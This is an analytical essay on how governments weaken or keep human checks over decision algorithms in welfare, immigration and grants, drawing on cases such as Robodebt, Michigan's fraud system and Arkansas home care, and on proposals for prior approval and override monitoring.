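In version 9.0, the agency changed eCAT to stop examiners from "inadvertently" using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision, but it didn't amend the regulation. The agency evidently thought it was preventing a mistake, and it may have been right. Talbert objects that it changed how a legal standard worked in every case without the public notice and comment that American law normally requires for binding rules. Arkansas's home care formula failed in court for a similar reason.

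Claimants who appeal to an administrative law judge get a new hearing and a new written decision, which limits eCAT's influence on their cases. Those who give up after the first refusal have only the explanation eCAT produced.

If the fraud tool worked like eCAT, it could generate an orderly page of reasons from the official's click. A judge could not tell from that page that the official had spent ten seconds on the case. To apply the European or British test, the judge would also need the computer logs.

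Talbert's proposal covers systems that officials must use in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, if those systems also limit the lawful reasoning officials can use and help to write the official record. Agencies would disclose the design features that restrict reasoning and treat important changes as possible new rules, but not every software update would go through rulemaking. These requirements would have exposed ICE's removal of the release recommendation, which the plaintiffs in New York had to reconstruct from case records.

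### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green, who co-authored the bail and loan experiments, reviewed 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research suggests they can't reliably do this.

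Rules against solely automated decisions are the weakest, because an agency can comply by adding a person with little to do. Giving that person discretion adds less protection than it seems to, because people often follow wrong advice, and many judges who overrule a risk tool do so to jail defendants the tool recommended releasing.

The policies that require meaningful oversight never define it precisely, but they suggest that the official must be able to overrule the tool, understand it and weigh all the other relevant information. Most officials in high-stakes settings can already overrule their tools. Explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists despite training and instructions to verify the output.

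Green argues that the result is a false sense of security. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried that a commercial risk score could be wrong or biased, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it concluded that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. If the score must not change a sentence, there's no reason to use it, and if it does change one, the court's original worries apply again.

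Australia's minister Bill Shorten offered the same reassurance when critics called the country's automated disability assessments "Roboplanning". He rejected the comparison with Robodebt because the assessments kept a human in the loop, iTnews reported. That difference is real, but how much it protects people depends on how often staff change plans and whether they change the right ones.

Green also thinks these policies shift blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had separately admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In the benefits office, the official would take the blame for a wrongly stopped payment, although somebody else bought the tool and set her workload.

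Green's reading of the evidence is somewhat too bleak. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's staff caught many wrong scores, but treats this as an exception. Those staff had information the tool lacked, as many officials do, whereas people in experiments usually see little that the algorithm hasn't already used. In the later Los Angeles experiment, a chatbot's advice also helped caseworkers on average. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a government shouldn't treat a human check as a safeguard until it has tested whether the check works.

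### Approving the tool beforehand

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it in high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to explain why the algorithm suits the task and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. It would publish this justification and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. Adding human oversight wouldn't make a tool acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy.

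The agency would have to run a trial in which officials used the fraud score under a realistic workload. Ten-second approvals would show up while the agency could still change the caseload or drop the tool. Green's procedure would also have stopped DOGE from building a contract-cutting tool in two days and using it immediately.

New South Wales has had something similar since 2021. According to iTnews, a committee reviews agencies' proposals for custom-built AI before they deploy it, though Green wants public approval, which goes further than review by an official committee. Public approval can also miss important changes. Senator Scarr's committee examined Australia's aged care rules, and he still missed the loss of the override. Reviewers can object only to what they understand, so the agency must say plainly what officials will no longer be able to do.

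Approval can also go out of date when a supplier updates the software. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools against set standards. Caputo expects this to reduce the burden on agencies and courts, because one audit can support thousands of decisions. But a good average result could make a court less willing to look at one bad decision.

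### Keeping individual review

If an approved tool handles 100,000 cases a year and is right in 98% of them, it gets 2,000 wrong, and no one reviewing it in advance can tell which 2,000. The British claimant whose savings came from a compensation payment needs someone to read her file, however well the bank search performs on average. Some decisions also have no answer that software could calculate. Green cites the philosopher Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context. One such decision was whether someone in Michigan meant to deceive the unemployment agency.

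Green doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms without human oversight either. The disagreement is over whether an official's presence should be enough to make a tool lawful. The law could require an agency to justify a tool before using it and still to give officials the time and power to correct it. The trial would show where their corrections help.

Regulators could also monitor how often officials disagree with an algorithm. Green reports that European and British authorities warn in their guidance that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. Such a rule would be easy to apply because the software can count overrides, and it would catch an office where everyone approves scores in ten seconds. Green objects that if a tool needs many overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

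A fixed minimum override rate would create a worse problem. Suppose a law required officials to override at least 5% of a tool's results, and the tool was wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. Officials would have to override at least 50 results, so at least 30 people would have a correct result replaced with a wrong one.

A low override rate would work better as a trigger for an investigation, because it can't by itself show whether the tool is good or the official is careless. If an office rarely overrode its software, the law could require experienced officials to decide a random sample of its cases again without seeing the scores. If they often reached a different answer, the law would treat the office's decisions as automated and give the people affected the rights that apply to automated decisions.

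## What the cases share and where they differ

Times in the table run from the tool's first use to the event in the preceding column. For Robodebt, they run from the manual phase of July 2015.

| Case | Tool's original role | Check lost or kept | Who changed it | Stated reason | How problems surfaced | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings | Consultants proposed a recommendation to an examiner | Lost: judgment about intent | State agency | Save money, find fraud | Appeals, then a lawsuit | 18 months |
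| Robodebt | Flag mismatches for officers | Lost: file reading, employer records | Department, with Cabinet approval | Recover overpayments | Press reports | 17 months |
| Arkansas home care | Inform a nurse | Lost: power to set hours | State department | Fairness between nurses | Lawsuit | Under 2 years |
| Australian home care | Advise an assessor, in trials | Lost: override | Government, in a budget round | Consistency | Complaints, Ombudsman's report | 12 months |
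| Polish job centres | Propose a profile | Kept, seldom used | Nobody | Target help better | Campaigners, auditors, court ruling | 4 years |
| VioGén, Spain | Estimate danger | Kept for raising scores | Nobody | Direct protection | Outside audit | 15 years |
| ICE detention | Recommend detention, bond or release | Kept, but the tool stopped recommending release | ICE | None known | Lawsuit | Nearly 3 years |
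| Home Office case selection | Suggest the next action | Kept, but rejecting takes more work | Home Office | Save searching time | Campaigners obtained manuals | Unknown |
| Allegheny County | Score reports | Kept and used | Nobody | Support staff | County disclosed a fault | Over a year |
| Kentucky bail | Inform a judge | Kept and used | Legislature added a default | Release more low-risk people | Research on court records | About 7 years |
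| VA contracts | Flag contracts | Kept, extent unclear | DOGE | Cut waste | Journalists obtained the code | About 3 months |
| Humanities grants | Label grants | Lost: chairman's and experts' judgment | DOGE, with the chairman giving way | Carry out presidential orders | Court-ordered disclosure | 10 months |
| Nevada appeals | Draft rulings | Kept | Nobody | Clear a backlog | No error figures known | Not applicable |

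Allegheny County disclosed its own scoring fault, but outsiders exposed most of the other problems. How long that took depended a good deal on when they got the records. Journalists had the VA's code within about three months, while lawyers in New York had to sue ICE just to get its release figures.

The last column also makes some agencies look more ignorant than they were. Kohl quotes Michigan's software vendor as saying the system worked as the state intended. According to the vendor, officials said "I guess maybe you should turn it off now" only after the newspapers took up the story.

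In Australia, the law firm Clayton Utz drafted advice in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but the social services department did not have it finalised or act on it. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), also describes a Federal Court challenge by a woman named Masterton, in which government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging couldn't establish her debt. The Department of Human Services recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case, when it could have defended the method and got a ruling. But it also sought the Solicitor-General's advice, which led to the end of averaging in November 2019.

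### Promised savings and too many cases

Governments often budget for a tool's savings before anyone has tested the tool. Australia counted on Robodebt's savings in its 2015 budget, then launched the scheme nationally without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual phase. It also decided during a budget round that the home care tool would be binding, before the tool entered regular use. InnovationAus blames the budget process for encouraging opportunistic proposals that overpromise.

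The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such savings and give them to the finance department to test. That would help most if the department asked how many cases the plan expects officials to read. Governments can still delay a tool that promises savings. Nevada expected five-minute rulings but delayed its launch when test results were disappointing.

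Robodebt's savings fell short partly because the online system worked so badly. The department had removed people from the process, and it had to bring in large numbers of short-term and agency staff to handle the resulting enquiries.

The department had created much of that workload itself. In September 2016 it began sending as many letters each week as the number of cases it had previously investigated in a year. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, which sets the "qualifying income" (SGI) on which sick pay and parental benefit depend, had less choice when claims surged during the pandemic. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026), the agency departed extensively from its own procedures during the pandemic and kept doing so for years because its budget was tight. It never decided that the checks were unnecessary. The risk of wrong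 decisions rose, and so did the number of reassessments.

Cutting staff makes the old process harder to restore. Michigan laid off hundreds of investigators around the time it introduced its system. Kohl writes that the software then decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had handled in either of the two previous decades, so even the old workforce would have struggled to review them. The VA's tool marked contracts as work for the department's own staff while officials planned to cut jobs there. Staff cuts are reversible, and Michigan returned fraud cases to investigators in 2015. But rebuilding a workforce uses up the savings, and new staff need time to learn the work.

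### Consistency, blame and contracts

Arkansas and Australia both justified a binding formula by pointing to differences between assessors, and the Polish ministry wanted job centres to reach similar decisions. The gain in consistency can be real. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) found that automation had made treatment more equal because every case went through the same automatic controls. When staff checked cases by hand, they still didn't always handle equivalent ones alike.

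Fear of blame can lead officials to accept a score or override it. It gave Polish clerks a reason to leave a profile unchanged, and Kentucky's judges a reason to overrule a recommendation of release. An agency that wants its staff to disagree honestly with a tool therefore has to look at which mistakes get them into trouble.

Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that discomfort with uncertainty was another reason people went along with a system whose flaws they recognised. That may explain some of the behaviour of lower-ranking staff. The promised savings and the dishonesty that two inquiries described explain more of the senior officials' conduct.

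InnovationAus lists vendors' sales pitches among the causes of government automation, but the vendors in these cases seem less responsible than that suggests. Michigan's consultants proposed keeping an examiner, although they also helped write the request for bids that asked for full automation. Australian officials designed Robodebt themselves. Contracts seem to matter more once a system is running. Michigan spent more than $45 million on its software, according to Kohl, and a replacement was then estimated to cost $78 million. In Australian home care, the department could use its contracts with assessors' employers to enforce the ban on overrides.

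A vendor can also spread one state's choices to others. Kohl reports that Michigan's system became the basis for software that other states could buy. The US Department of Labor has since issued guidance that bars states from using such systems to make determinations without human review.

### When an agency will pay for a check

A simple model shows how a sensible agency can drop a check that is worth having. Let *c* be the cost of checking one case, *p* the chance that the software is wrong, *q* the chance that the check catches the error, and *L* the harm if nobody catches it. Counting everyone's losses, the check is worth doing if:

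- *c* < *p* × *q* × *L*

If the agency bears only a share *s* of the harm, it saves money by keeping the check only if:

- *c* < *p* × *q* × *s* × *L*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check costs $40, the software is wrong in 5% of cases, an official catches 60% of the errors, and each uncaught error does $4,000 of harm. The check prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $4,000 = $120 of harm per case, three times its cost. Whether the agency keeps the check depends on *s*.

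| What the agency has to face | Share of harm it bears (*s*) | Value of the check to the agency | Does it keep a $40 check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints only | 10% | $12 | No |
| Complaints and appeals | 25% | $30 | No |
| Complaints, appeals and compensation | 40% | $48 | Yes |
| All the harm | 100% | $120 | Yes |

A successful appeal raises *s* by making the agency return the money. Compensation raises it further by covering losses that a refund doesn't, such as months of distress or a ruined credit record. In this example, the agency keeps the human check once it bears more than a third of the harm.

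Real agencies can keep *s* low in several ways. In Michigan, a fraud finding became final if the person missed the 30-day deadline, even if the notice had never arrived. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) says that in some newer Australian systems, a tribunal can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. The Department of Human Services avoided a ruling that might have applied to everyone else by cancelling Masterton's debt. Class actions and published tribunal decisions make keeping *s* low harder, because one person's success can help thousands of others.

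Compensation also comes late. A judge approved the second Robodebt settlement more than six years after the government stopped averaging incomes. A manager who has to meet this year's savings target may not worry about compensation that would be due six years later.

In Michigan, *s* may even have been negative, because the state collected penalties on false findings that nobody contested. A check that caught one of these findings would have reduced the state's revenue, even if the check itself had been free.

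In the model, some checks aren't worth keeping. If officials approve cases without really reading them and catch only 10% of errors, the $40 check prevents just $20 of harm. That check wouldn't be justified even if the agency bore all the harm, so the agency would have to give officials more time or find another safeguard, such as checking only the riskiest cases. If the software is wrong in 20% of those cases, a careful check is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 × $4,000 = $48, even to an agency that bears only a tenth of the harm.

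So far the model treats each error as separate, but a bad rule repeats the same error. In 100,000 cases, a 5% error rate would cause 5,000 people a total of $20 million in harm. Reading 200 random files would cost $8,000 and catch about six errors, which might be enough to reveal a common cause. An agency that bears only 10% of the harm would still save up to $2 million by finding and fixing that cause early. Narrow self-interest can therefore explain why an agency stops reading every file, but not why it launches a tool without testing a sample. Deadlines and a reluctance to learn what the test would show are better explanations for that.

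### Different tools hide different mistakes

Fixed rules caused the harm in Michigan and in Robodebt, and a lawyer could have found the fault by reading them. A learned model can be unfair in a way that can't be seen in any one case file. After the data protection authority intervened, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency suspended one that chose people for fraud investigations. Journalists had found that it wrongly flagged some groups more than others, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authorities suspend 'discriminatory' AI model*.

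Britain's Department for Work and Pensions assessed a model that vets Universal Credit payments and found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality, according to Computer Weekly. A disparity doesn't prove unfairness, since groups may differ in ways that matter to the claim. But an official who carefully reads individual files could still miss one, because it appears only when someone compares thousands of cases.

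It also matters whether a tool accuses people or allocates help. Someone whom Michigan accused of fraud knew whether she had lied, once she found out about the accusation. Someone who gets level 3 home care instead of level 4 may not know that the tool made a mistake. Tammy Dobbs in Arkansas could tell that something was wrong because the formula cut hours she already had, but a new applicant has no earlier figure for comparison. Complaints and appeals are therefore a poor way to find errors in tools that allocate help, so blind reviews are more important for those tools.

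How officials lost their influence affects how they can get it back. A department can rewrite a manual in a day, but changing Australia's home care rules may take an act of parliament. When the change is in the code, as with ICE's list of recommendations, outsiders first have to discover it. Polish clerks had stopped using a power they still held, so there was no ban to repeal. Poland's parliament solved this by removing the consequences of the score.

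### Whether a bad rule was the real problem

A sceptic could argue that the focus on human checks is misplaced. Robodebt used an unlawful method and Michigan treated a failure to respond as fraud, so officials applying the same rules would have reached the same wrong results, only more slowly.

Human officials can apply a bad rule for a long time. Norway's welfare agency, prosecutors and courts, including the Supreme Court, misapplied European rules on benefits in cases going back to 1994. The problem became public in 2019, and the agency's internal investigations found that at least 7,510 people had received wrongful decisions. In Britain, staff worked for a decade from guidance that misstated the law on carers' earnings.

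Robodebt's manual phase also supports the sceptic, because officers raised unlawful debts by hand. But they had stopped asking employers for records, and they took on 100,000 cases, five times the old annual number. The old process was slow because checking took work, and having a person raise the debts did not preserve that checking.

Slowing the scheme down would have spared many people. At the old rate of about 20,000 investigations a year, the department would have examined roughly 87,000 cases between July 2015 and November 2019, but it carried out more than 1.1 million reviews. Under the old rules, officers would also have tried to find out what people actually earned before averaging their pay. The Royal Commission, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

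In Michigan, the bad rule and the missing check are hard to separate, because the rule about unanswered questionnaires replaced an examiner's judgment about intent. An examiner free to judge intent could have rejected the result, but staff who had to follow the rule added little protection.

The Arkansas case is the clearest evidence against the sceptic. The coding error for cerebral palsy had nothing to do with the merits of the policy, so a nurse with the power to change the hours could have corrected them for the people she visited without waiting for a court.

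The bad rule therefore explains well why Robodebt's debts were unlawful, but less well why there were so many. The remedies differ too. To prevent unlawful policies, the Royal Commission wanted every budget proposal to state whether it needed a change in the law and to include any legal advice on that. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms since the scandal better protect individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural causes. That criticism also applies to human review, because an official who reads every file still works for a government that may want the debts.

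### Cases that nobody investigates

These cases came to attention mostly because someone sued, complained or published an investigation, so they can't show how often advisory tools go wrong. By 2020, 64 of 142 US federal agencies had tried AI or machine learning, according to MeriTalk, and by 2025 the government's inventory listed thousands of uses. Few of them have received nearly as much scrutiny as the humanities grants did. Some must work well, and others may be failing without anyone outside the agency knowing.

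*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu attributes this to efficient administrations absorbing failures internally, so the public hears about fewer of them. Such administrations may also make fewer mistakes, and a count of public incidents can't separate the two explanations.

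The same selection problem weakens the argument about pressures. Savings targets, backlogs and demands for consistency are common across government, including in agencies whose tools work well. To show that these pressures cause agencies to drop checks, researchers would need to compare similar agencies under similar pressure, including those that kept the checks.

### Simple decisions without an official

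Full automation has a long record in some benefit and tax offices. Sweden has used it since the 1970s. The Swedish audit of 2020 surveyed 13 agencies that had made 148 million decisions the year before, 121 million of them (82%) by computer with no person involved and no AI. The auditors looked closely at parental benefit, income tax and learner's driving permits, and found that people got decisions faster without higher administrative costs. They could attribute lower costs to automation only for parental benefit. The agencies did far too little to check whether automated decisions were correct, so the evidence of success is better for speed than for accuracy.

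Norway's child benefit is an easy case because births are already recorded in a reliable register and the rule requires little judgment. When the population system records a birth, it triggers payments to the mother, who doesn't have to apply. Parents whose child was born abroad still have to apply. Larsson and Haldar (2021) use the scheme in *Can Computers Automate Welfare?* to examine the concern that such systems make welfare less accessible to some people.

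Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, also automates some decisions on pensions, parental benefit and unemployment benefit. *Digitalisation of social protection* (Dubois and Peroni, 2025) reports that computers granted 61% of parental benefits in 2023 but only 22% of unemployment benefits. Staff assess every refusal of sickness benefit, and Norway doesn't allow automatic decisions where the law leaves room for discretion, as it does for disability benefit. Refusals are the decisions Nav has the least financial reason to pay staff to check, because most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant, whereas a wrongly granted benefit loses the state money.

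Finland's benefits agency, Kela, automates decisions it can make by applying the law to known facts, and it doesn't use machine learning for them. It tells people by letter that a computer made the decision and how to appeal. But Kela also automatically cancels certain benefits when people don't answer a request for information. That is much milder than accusing them of fraud, as Michigan did, though it carries some of the same risk for anyone who never saw the request.

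Even a good system can make many mistakes when it handles millions of cases. Riksrevisionen's *Fastställande av SGI* (2026), the full Swedish report on qualifying income, found that when people had supplied new figures, decisions usually matched their real income. But about 7.5 million of the 9 million decisions each year reuse an earlier figure after only limited checks, and those decisions become less accurate as the figure ages. People often confirm the old amount when it is wrong, much as welfare recipients under Robodebt confirmed an annual total without knowing how the department would use it.

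The auditors estimated that out-of-date figures lead to about 40,000 underpayments a year. If each underpayment comes from one reused figure, roughly one in 190 reused figures causes an underpayment. That rate is low but still affects many families. The estimate does not count people who are overpaid.

Even a simple rule needs reliable information. Sweden almost completely automated a scheme that compensates employers for high sick-pay costs. According to *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023), employers' figures had contained many errors before the scheme began, and the government knew that automation would raise the risk of wrong payments. The system included programmed and random checks, but the scheme's design made it hard to control. The computer had to rely on figures from the employers who would receive the money, rather than on facts somebody had already verified, such as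 those in a birth register.
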